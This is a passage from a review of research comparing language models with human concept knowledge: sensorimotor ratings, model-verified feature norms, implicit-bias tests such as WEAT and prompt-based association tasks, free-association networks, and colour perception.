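| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Xu, Peng and colleagues describe a gradual decline in agreement with human ratings from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor attributes, but the pattern is less regular in the individual models. For the two OpenAI models, agreement hardly changes between the non-sensorimotor and sensory domains, then drops in the motor domain. The two Google models lose most of their agreement by the sensory domain and no more in the motor domain.

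People may themselves agree less about movements, so a second analysis tests, for each attribute, whether a model agrees with a person less than another person does. GPT-4 showed no evidence of a shortfall on any of the seven non-sensorimotor attributes, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five body parts. The other three models fell short on every sensory and motor attribute. The decline is therefore probably real, although the human benchmark for the Lancaster norms uses only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each body part.

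GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for valence and concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Arousal doesn't fit the pattern of weaker agreement on sensorimotor attributes, because it is classed as non-sensorimotor but its correlation was only 0.64.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, learned from text alone. The newer models improved most on attributes that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as imageability, and less on ones that don't, such as taste. The strength of an attribute's correlation with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across attributes for the OpenAI models and 26% for the Google models. This suggests that images helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model,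 performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may produce much of the same improvement.

### Words that children learn early

More recent results make the boundary between the domains look less clear. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) compares ratings from people and four 2024 models for 695 words that children learn early, on 21 attributes. All four models' ratings correlated with people's above 0.82 for concreteness, imageability and how easily a person can physically interact with a thing. The models did poorly on actions of the head and on iconicity, which is how much a word sounds like its meaning, as "zigzag" does. They also did poorly on arousal, an emotional attribute that requires no particular sense, with correlations below 0.45. So the models could judge which things people can handle, but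 were bad at judging some of the movements involved.

Agreement was weakest for function words. People rate "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models gave all these words low ratings. The models had to rate the entire list of 695 words in each prompt, which may have made their ratings less accurate.

Hagihara and Miyazawa also compared ratings of each attribute with the age at which children learn the words. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to exaggerate these relations. For example, children learn words that people associate with babies somewhat earlier. The correlation between this association and age was −0.29 with human ratings and −0.52 with GPT-4o's ratings. The two Llama models in the study showed no significant overall exaggeration.

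Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that the models may not be at fault, because noise in human ratings weakens their correlation with anything else. But if noise fully explained the baby ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings were what people would give without noise, the reliability of the human averages would be about (0.29/0.52)² = 0.31, which is very low for ratings averaged over many people. Noise also can't explain the results for arousal, whose correlation with age was −0.03 in the human ratings, −0.25 in GPT-4o's and +0.25 in GPT-4o-mini's. A psychologist who used either model in place of participants would have found a relation that the human data don't show, in a direction that depended on the model.

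### Norms that models helped to write

Despite such errors, models can check features far faster than people can. Suresh and colleagues used them to build NOVA, a set of norms for 786 concepts and about 8,200 features. People supplied all the features, and models then verified them across about 6.4 million concept-feature pairs. FLAN-T5 judged every pair that people hadn't listed, and GPT-4o checked the 534,010 that FLAN-T5 had accepted. A feature counted as true of a concept only if both models accepted it.

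To choose this procedure, the researchers had people judge 10,545 of the pairs. They disagreed on about 40% of them, and on the 6,122 pairs where they were unanimous, the models reached a *d*′ above 3. Verification raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700 and lowered the share of features belonging to only one concept from 78% to 5%.

NOVA also predicted human similarity judgements better than the original lists did. The test used 1,424 triplets on which the two disagreed. For example, NOVA placed "accordion" closer to "flute" than to "geyser", while the original lists placed it closer to "geyser". The majority of 31 participants agreed with NOVA on 86.2% of the triplets. Static fastText embeddings predicted 60.4%.

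This is good evidence that the added features reflect what people know, but the human lists were at a disadvantage because nobody had verified them. The gain may come from verification itself, so a list that people had fully verified might have done as well or better. The triplets were also ones where the two sets of norms differed most, so 86.2% is not an estimate of how NOVA would do on ordinary triplets.

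Whether such norms can still be used to test models depends on which judgments came from models. In NOVA, people supplied only about 20 of the 700 true features per concept, so about 97% came from models. Where GPT-4o was wrong, a new model would score higher by repeating the mistake than by answering correctly. The validation limits this problem on questions where people are unanimous, but people disagree on many questions, and for those the norms use the models' answers even though there is no human consensus.

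Training on human norms creates a similar problem. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) fits a mapping from word embeddings to the Lancaster ratings of over 34,000 words, and *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes training language models on the same norms. After such training, a language model's agreement with people is not evidence of what it learned from ordinary text, even on words left out of the training, and the same is true of models trained on human similarity data.

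Norms that models helped to write are still useful for studying people, as long as human judgements confirm the results. For testing models, it is safer to score them only on answers that people gave, such as NOVA's 10,545 human-checked pairs. If a model had written the concreteness norms, "in" and "because" would have the same low rating, and a new model that failed to distinguish them would appear to agree perfectly with people.

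## Word associations and the Word Embedding Association Test

Feature lists and ratings record what people report when they have time to think about a concept. Psychologists also study quicker associations, which a person may have without endorsing them, by timing people's responses or asking for the first words that come to mind. Researchers have adapted both methods to language models.

### The Implicit Association Test

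The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, is a sorting task with two keys. In one version, people sort names of flowers, names of insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words. In one part, they press the left key for flowers and pleasant words and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another part, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, which suggests that they associate pleasantness more with flowers than with insects. The effect size is the difference between the average response times in the two parts (on a logarithmic scale) divided by their standard deviation. It was 1.35 for the first 32 participants, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

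Psychologists dispute what the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes two views. The traditional view is that the IAT detects personal attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to report. A more recent view is that people automatically learn which things tend to occur together around them, so their scores reflect their environment at least as much as their own opinions. If the more recent view is right, text from the same environment should contain similar associations.

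### From reaction times to cosines

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) tested this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses the word lists from IAT studies but replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. Let *A* be the pleasant words and *B* the unpleasant ones. The association score of a word *w* is its average cosine with the first list minus its average cosine with the second:

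*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = meanₐ cos(*w*, *a*) − mean_b cos(*w*, *b*)

If *X* is the list of flowers and *Y* the list of insects, the effect size is

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together)

Suppose "tulip" scores 0.20, "daisy" 0.10, "wasp" −0.10 and "flea" −0.20. The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is √(0.10/3) = 0.183, so *d* is 0.30/0.183, or about 1.6.

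If all four scores were ten times smaller, *d* would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink too. *d* therefore measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how strong the associations are. Adding 0.20 to every score doesn't change *d* either, although "wasp" would then be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. A high *d* can't show whether insects are unpleasant or just less pleasant than flowers, so some variants of WEAT score one group at a time. Because the standard deviation covers both groups, *d* also can't exceed 2.

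To test significance, the researcher divides the same words into two equal groups in every possible way. The *p* value is the proportion of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words allow six divisions, and in the example the real division gives the largest difference, so *p* is 1/6, the smallest value possible with two words a side. Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only differences larger than the real one, which would make *p* zero here. With eight words a side there are 12,870 divisions. A small *p* means the result is unlikely to come from an arbitrary division of these words, but it doesn't measure variation between people, because the "subjects" of the test are words.

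### What Caliskan and colleagues found

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that its developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. All eight IAT findings they tested appeared in the vectors, in the same direction as in people:

| Groups compared | Attributes | People, *d* | GloVe, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
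| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The human and GloVe effects agree only in direction. Across the eight tests, their sizes have a correlation of −0.14, so larger effects in people did not go with larger ones in the vectors. Eight tests are too few to establish much, and Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of effect sizes directly. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used word vectors to predict people's attitudes in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, and they point out that little research had examined how to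 predict implicit attitudes accurately.

Caliskan and colleagues also used names from a field experiment in which employers were 50% more likely to offer interviews to applicants with European American names than to applicants with African American names and identical résumés. The European American names were again closer to the pleasant words, with a *d* of 1.50, or 1.28 with a different list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

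In another test, they scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones, and divided each score by the standard deviation of the occupation's cosines with all the gendered words. The resulting scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of each occupation's American workers who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women use, a similar score correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

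The flower and instrument tests are important evidence about conceptual structure. If only the racial and gender associations had appeared, the large amount of prejudiced writing on the web might have explained them. But the vectors also reflect that people find tulips more pleasant than wasps, a preference few people write to promote. The occupation scores reflect a fact about employment. Ordinary text therefore seems to carry human associations in general, including harmful ones.

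### Objections to WEAT

With only eight words on each side, one unusual word can noticeably change *d*, and a researcher could choose words that give the desired result. Caliskan and colleagues largely avoided this by taking their lists from psychologists, and they report similar results with another embedding and another body of text. But they tested only associations that people were known to have, so WEAT's success on every test doesn't show whether it would also find associations that people lack.

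Word frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation. Caliskan and colleagues removed some African American names that were too rare in the text, then removed the same number of European American names at random. This kept the groups equal in size but did not make the remaining names equally common. If pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and vectors partly encode frequency, common names will be closer to pleasant words regardless of what people associate with them. Researchers can test for this by matching the lists for frequency. Frequency is a less likely explanation for the occupation result because it would have to correlate almost perfectly with the share of women in 50 occupations.

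Critics also object that the associations in a model's vectors often fail to predict its behaviour. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, describe several studies in which bias in a model's vectors did not consistently correlate with bias in its output. This is a serious problem for anyone using WEAT to check whether a model is safe to use in hiring, but it matters less for studying the structure of the vectors. Psychologists have also had mixed results using the IAT to predict what people do.

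The test is also harder to apply to contextual models, because they don't give each word a single vector. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into a bland sentence, such as "This is a daisy", and compares the sentences' vectors. The result depends on the choice of sentence, and researchers can't run SEAT on models whose vectors are private, so many use prompts instead.

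### A word association test for chatbots

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with models that appeared unbiased. When a standard benchmark asked GPT-4 about people without giving it enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2025, instead gave models a shuffled list of words and asked them to write one of two names after each, such as "Julia" or "Ben". If *a* and *b* are the two names, and the stereotype links them with the word lists *A* and *B*,

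bias = (share of *a*'s words that come from *A*) + (share of *b*'s words that come from *B*) − 1

The score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if every choice goes against it. In one run, GPT-4 assigned each of 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which gives a score of 1.

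Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of them. But the associations with sexual orientation favoured gay people, and Apsel and Jones count only 15 stereotypes with significant bias in the expected direction. Scores were highest for race, especially when the choices were the words "black" and "white". They were lower for African names, and there was no significant bias for Asian or Hispanic names. "Black" and "dark" have negative meanings unrelated to people, which may account for part of the racial score.

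The test has no neutral option. A model that associates science with boys only slightly more than with girls may still choose "boy" every time, so a score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. WEAT's *d* has the same limitation.

To see whether the associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues had models invent two people and assign them to different roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the candidate with a Black name for a secretarial job and the candidate with a white name for an executive one. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time. In a combined test, each point of word-association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The prompt test predicted decisions better than a measure based on vectors.

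Both results are weaker than they sound. GPT-4 did the two tasks in sequence in the same prompt, so its word choices were in its context when it made the decision, and it may simply have stayed consistent with them. The vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model because GPT-4's own were not available. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model's answers predict its decisions better than its own vectors would.

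A gap between direct and indirect tests also appears in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a question-answering benchmark that can indicate a person's social group through characteristics instead of naming it. When the questions didn't contain enough information to answer, all eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) were more biased with indirect cues than when the group was named. The three closed models scored nearly the same either way, so a model that does well on direct questions doesn't always do worse on indirect ones.

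### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones gave the prompt test to four families of models with and without such reasoning, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each:

| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
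| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The clearest evidence that reasoning can lower the score comes from Claude, because Apsel and Jones tested the same model with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI figures come from two models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step, which may not have the same effect as built-in reasoning.

They then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some words that people rate as neutral usually appear near positive or negative words. For example, "cause" tends to come before words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" before words like "peace" and "health". The models had to write one of these neutral words after each word in a list of clearly positive and negative words. Without reasoning, the models showed the expected associations overall, and reasoning produced no significant change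 in any model family.

Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply the values it learned in training, which cover stereotypes about people but not the words that "cause" usually appears with. The results fit that explanation, although the second experiment used only eight neutral words. If the explanation is correct, the lower scores show that the model is controlling its answers, and the associations may still be in its vectors. In that case, prompting a reasoning model is a poor way to assess the structure that WEAT was designed to measure.

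### Giving the chatbot test to people

Bai and colleagues cautioned against comparing their scores with IAT scores, because their test uses a model's word choices while the IAT uses reaction times. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, made the comparison more direct by giving the prompt test to people. Straattaal is a kind of urban Dutch with many words from the languages of migrant communities, such as "doekoe" for money (standard Dutch "geld").

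In an ordinary IAT, 83 Dutch speakers strongly associated Straattaal words with names like Mohamed and Samira, and standard Dutch words with names like Thomas and Laura. Their average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2. The prompt test, run on seven models with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents, gave average biases ranging from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

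Forty other people took four versions of the prompt test, with six words from each variety. Their average bias was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 tests they gave every Straattaal word to one name and every standard word to the other. Saying that the test was about Straattaal and migration raised the models' scores by 0.36 but made no difference to people's scores. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that people probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. They call the test indirect because it doesn't require people to state an opinion, but not implicit, because it doesn't seem to detect automatic associations.

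The argument is persuasive, but it relies on the pattern of answers, not their timing, and strong automatic associations could also lead someone to sort every word the same way. Still, if people can get a near-perfect score by following a simple rule, a high score from a model is not evidence of an automatic process, and it is unclear what such a process would be in a model.

Oldenhof and colleagues also had people and models rate the two varieties directly. People's IAT scores hardly correlated with their ratings of how closely each variety was tied to migration (0.19), while the models' prompt scores correlated with the models' own ratings at 0.58. Models may use the same learned associations in both tasks. However, the human correlation compares individuals, while the model correlation compares seven models under three sets of instructions. A model that had learned little about Straattaal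 would show weak associations on both tasks, which would raise the correlation.

### Free associations

Free association, the task behind most of the SimLex-999 pairs, involves no forced choices. The largest English collection, Small World of Words, contains about 3 million responses to about 12,000 cue words. For each cue, 100 people were asked for three responses. The project also has norms in other languages, including Mandarin Chinese and German (*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, 2026).

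Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave the same cues to Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They also matched the number of repetitions, but asking one model the same question 100 times is closer to asking one person 100 times than to asking 100 people, so we should expect less variety. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes earlier comparisons in which models' responses overlapped little with people's and were considerably less diverse.

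To compare the results, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella turned each set of norms into a network that links cues to responses. They kept only words in the WordNet database and associations that came up at least twice:

| Source | Words | Links | Average links per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26 |
| Mistral | 20,339 | 199,103 | 20 |
| Llama 3 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28 |
| Haiku | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8 |

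Haiku's network is much sparser than the human one, but Llama 3's is larger, so not all models have low diversity. A larger network isn't necessarily more human-like. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used each set of norms to predict separate ratings of words' emotional meaning and concreteness. The human norms had fewer responses but covered more vocabulary, and they predicted the ratings best on all four scales.

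The networks can also be used to test people and models for bias in the same way. The researcher activates a word such as "man" and lets the activation spread. At every step, each active word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If "man" starts with 100 units and its only links are to "woman", with strength 30, and "strong", with strength 10, it passes them 37.5 and 12.5 units. Psychologists use the same procedure to model priming, in which seeing one word makes a person recognise a related word faster. Abramski and colleagues activated words such as "man" and "woman" and measured how much activation reached 50 stereotypically male or female adjectives.

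All four networks showed gender stereotypes, which were strongest overall in the human network. The networks differed more on religion. "Muslim" had relatively negative associations in the human network and more positive ones in all three models. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have corrected some biases so far that they reversed them. If so, a chatbot's free associations reflect its later training as well as the text it first learned from.

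Agreement also depends on which people provide the norms. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared two small open models with word associations from four groups: Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders, and Chinese participants. The study used 881 cues shared by all four groups and measured the share of human associations among the model's top 20, giving more weight to common ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.5% for Americans, 35.9% for Britons, 33.7% for Australians and New Zealanders, and 24.0% for Chinese participants. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, followed the same order. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards American culture. They shortened the lists to equal lengths, but the number of participants still differed greatly between groups, so without a noise ceiling for each group it is unclear how much of the difference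 is cultural.

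## Colour words and perceptual colour space

Language models tend to match people less well on sensory attributes than on other attributes, but many sensory tests rely on word ratings, which depend on how people understand the question. Colour allows a cleaner test because vision scientists have measured how similar colours look. Researchers can compare the distance between a model's vectors for "red" and "orange" with the measured distance between the two colours.

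### A map of perceived colour

The usual map is CIELAB, an international standard that gives each colour three coordinates. *L* runs from black to white, *a* from green to red, and *b* from blue to yellow. The simplest measure of the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance:

Δ*E* = √((*L*₁ − *L*₂)² + (*a*₁ − *a*₂)² + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)²)

Colours at (50, 60, 40) and (50, 57, 44) are 5 units apart. People can just notice a difference of about 2.3 units under controlled conditions, so they could tell these two apart.

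CIELAB only approximates human judgement, especially for colours that are far apart. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings of 93 colours by 426 people with normal colour vision. CIELAB distances correlated with the average ratings at 0.71. People also sort colours into overlapping categories, such as red and dark red. Distances alone don't record these categories, as Igali and Shamoi (2026) point out in *Beyond Color Geometry*. A model could therefore agree perfectly with people and still match CIELAB imperfectly.

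A text-only model is trained without images, but its training data probably includes many colour coordinates. Web pages specify colours with hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, so #FF0000 is pure red. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that these codes appear in the same pages as ordinary sentences. A model may therefore learn about colour partly from the codes, as well as from sentences about skies and tomatoes.

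### Eighteen colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with three early transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used an existing dataset in which 51 Americans each named 330 Munsell chips, standard colour samples that cover the range of visible colours. They kept the 18 most common names and placed each in CIELAB at the average position of the chips given that name.

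To get a model's vector for "red", the study averaged over 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", using the same sentences for every colour. Beyond some distance two colours look different and that is all, so the study converted each CIELAB distance *d* into a similarity, exp(−0.001*d*²). This is 0.90 for colours 10 units apart, 0.08 at 50 units and practically zero at 100. The study then compared these similarities with the model's using representational similarity analysis (RSA), scored with Kendall's τ.

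They also fitted a linear map from the vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of individual chips. The map's score is the share of variance explained on held-out chips, minus the share explained after shuffling the chips' colours.

| Source of vectors | RSA (τ) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence statistics | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
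| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The RSA scores for fastText, BERT and ELECTRA were significantly above zero, and shuffling the colours removed the effect. Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models match colour space more closely than simpler methods do. The RSA results hardly support this, since BERT's best layer scored only 0.01 higher than fastText.

The linear map's result looks much stronger, but much of its score probably comes from the human naming data. If people called a chip "blue" 60% of the time and "turquoise" 40%, its vector was 0.6 times the vector for "blue" plus 0.4 times the vector for "turquoise". A regression can recover the naming proportions from these blends if the 18 word vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors of this length almost always are. With a weak penalty on the weights, 18 random vectors would therefore predict the chips' colours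 about as well as BERT's. Shuffling the chips' colours can't reveal this problem, because it also breaks the link between colours and names. A better control would assign the word vectors to the wrong colour words.

Larger models aligned better. Across five sizes of BERT, the best layer's RSA score rose from 0.08 in the smallest to 0.16 in the second largest and 0.24 in the largest, though it dipped slightly at one size. The average over layers rose too, so the trend isn't just the result of having more layers to choose from.

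The representations of warm colours, such as red and yellow, matched their positions in CIELAB more closely than those of cool colours. The match was worse for colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", presumably because such phrases contain little information about how things look. It was better for words that often modify nouns and appear with a wide range of them.

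### Thousands of descriptions in several languages

Loyola and colleagues tested five newer text-only models and one that also takes images. Their main dataset has 8,521 colour descriptions in ten languages, mostly practical ones like "light blue" or "dull teal". A second dataset has 21,364 names in six languages, which are more inventive, such as "garden's darkest night".

For practical English descriptions, each text-only model's CKA with CIELAB peaked at about 0.2. The peak came in the first few layers, and in three of the five models at the input, before any processing. By the last layer, the score had typically fallen by about 80%. The same pattern appeared in a dataset cut to 122 descriptions to match a set of Munsell chips, though all the scores were somewhat higher, as expected for CKA with fewer items.

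Scores depended strongly on whether a description contained a basic colour term, such as "red" or "green". The paper puts the difference at three to four times, and its figures for the best layer are at the top of that range or slightly above it:

| Model | With basic term, best layer | Without, best layer | With basic term, last layer | Without, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
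| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms anchor a description to a familiar region of colour space. A simpler possible explanation is that descriptions sharing a token such as "green" get similar averaged vectors even without training, and their colours are also close in CIELAB. Shared tokens would have the most effect at the input, where scores were often highest. Testing an untrained model would show how much they contribute.

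The paper proposes that the decline in later layers occurs because those layers prepare to predict the next word, which doesn't require keeping similar colours together. Some of the information remains from the model's early layers onward, though. A linear probe on Mistral-7B's sixth layer distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy. The paper also reports that probe accuracy tracks alignment with CIELAB, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations it tested were significant, and 5% would be expected by chance.

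The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Abdou and colleagues found a significant match, but with a τ of 0.24 it is also weak, like the one Loyola and colleagues found. The high scores in the earlier study come from a linear map, which needs only a few dozen of a vector's dimensions, whereas CKA uses them all. The items also differ, since averaging one common word over hundreds of matched sentences removes most of the information unrelated to colour, while a phrase like "shark skin" adds information about sharks. BERT and ELECTRA also learned from the context on both sides of a word, so their last layers do a different job from those of a model that predicts the next word.

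Loyola and colleagues also checked whether a model arranged the same colours in the same way when given their names in different languages, such as French and Korean. This agreement was higher, at roughly 0.15 to 0.7. It averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at the input, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, but do not learn the geometry of colour perception.

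That may be right, but the two ranges of scores aren't directly comparable. CIELAB has three dimensions, while both sides of the comparison between languages have thousands, and most of the languages have only a few hundred descriptions. With so many dimensions and so few descriptions, uncorrected CKA gives high scores even to unrelated data. Shuffled data scored near zero against CIELAB, and the comparison between languages needs the same shuffling check to establish how much higher its scores really are.

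### Asking models how things look, sound and taste

Prompting gives much higher agreement than reading vectors. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. They averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with human data:

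| Domain | What the prompt contained | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequencies in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Hex codes | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Names of flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Names of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Correlations were high in the three domains where the prompt gave physical measurements. The loudness test used eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, so a model could do well by subtracting one number from the other. Agreement was moderate for taste and timbre, where the prompt gave only words.

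People hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, although notes less than an octave apart are closer in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at the octave, so arithmetic on frequencies doesn't fully explain them. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic ratios. It may have learned about these from what people have written about music, which would still be learning about perception from text.

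The pitch and consonant data were new, so the models can't have memorised them, but the colour data date from 1954. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its improvement over the older models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16), which suggests that images weren't the main reason for the improvement.

Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as on a par with people for pitch and consonants, because its correlations with human judgments were as high as those between two halves of the participants. For consonants, this overstates GPT-4's performance. If the halves correlate at 0.46, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.63, so the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is 0.79. GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 is 72% of that.

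They also had people and models choose among 15 names for each of the 330 Munsell chips, in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 divided the blues roughly this way when prompted in Russian, although the hex codes were the same in both languages. Its choices still differed from people's for some chips. In English, for example, it preferred "turquoise" for 46 chips, while people preferred it for 15.

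### Matching colours without labels

A correlation between two sets of distances uses the labels, because the researcher tells the computer which row in each table is red. It can also be high when only the broad layout matches. Kawakita and colleagues therefore removed the labels and tried to recover them from the distances alone, using a method called Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. It looks for the match Γ that minimises

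Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where *D* and *D*′ are the two tables of distances, Γᵢₖ is the weight for matching item *i* in the first table with item *k* in the second, and the sum covers every combination of two items from each. Only afterwards does the researcher look at the labels and count how many colours the method matched with themselves.

Matching a model's colours to people's by distance alone, without labels, works only if each colour has a distinctive pattern of distances to the others. Suppose people place red and orange 0.2 apart, red and blue 0.8, and orange and blue 1.0, while a model's unlabelled items X, Y and Z have distances of 0.3 for X–Y, 0.7 for X–Z and 0.9 for Y–Z. If X is red, Y orange and Z blue, the squared differences between the two sets of distances add up to 0.03. Swapping red and orange raises the total to 0.11, and the other four matches are worse still, so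 the lowest total gives the correct match. If people had placed red and orange equally far from blue, swapping them would not change the total. On a perfectly even colour circle, any rotation would fit equally well, and the philosophers' inverted-spectrum argument relies on a similar symmetry.

With 93 colours, a random match would get about one right. These are the results against people with normal colour vision:

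| Source of distances | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | 0.62 | 11 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5 |

GPT-4 received only hex codes, with no human ratings as examples. Its success is strong evidence that its answers reproduce fine detail in human colour similarity. It also can't just have computed distances from the hex codes, since those distances matched only five colours. But GPT-4 had trained on images, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

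Low match counts are harder to interpret. CIELAB's correlation is only slightly below GPT-4's, yet it matched 81 fewer colours. A small distortion in a nearly symmetrical structure can make a rotated or mirrored match fit best, and almost every colour is then mismatched. GPT-3.5's errors were milder, because the method mostly matched its colours with similar ones. Ratings by 257 people with red–green colour blindness matched those of people with normal vision on only seven colours.

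Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4's colour similarity ratings with people's because the model's vectors weren't available. A model can produce human-like ratings for pairs of hex codes even if none of its layers arranges colours as people do, so GPT-4's result is compatible with the weak alignment that Loyola and colleagues found inside smaller models.

### What people born blind know about colour

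People blind from birth can learn how colours relate to each other only through language, so they are a natural comparison for text-only models. In the 1970s, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper tested six blind adults, who separated warm colours from cool ones, but their judgements showed almost no order beyond that.

*Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) compared 16 students blind from early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight later and 16 who could see. The students ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. A two-dimensional map of each group's rankings showed a colour circle running from red through yellow, green and blue to violet. The early-blind group's circle differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

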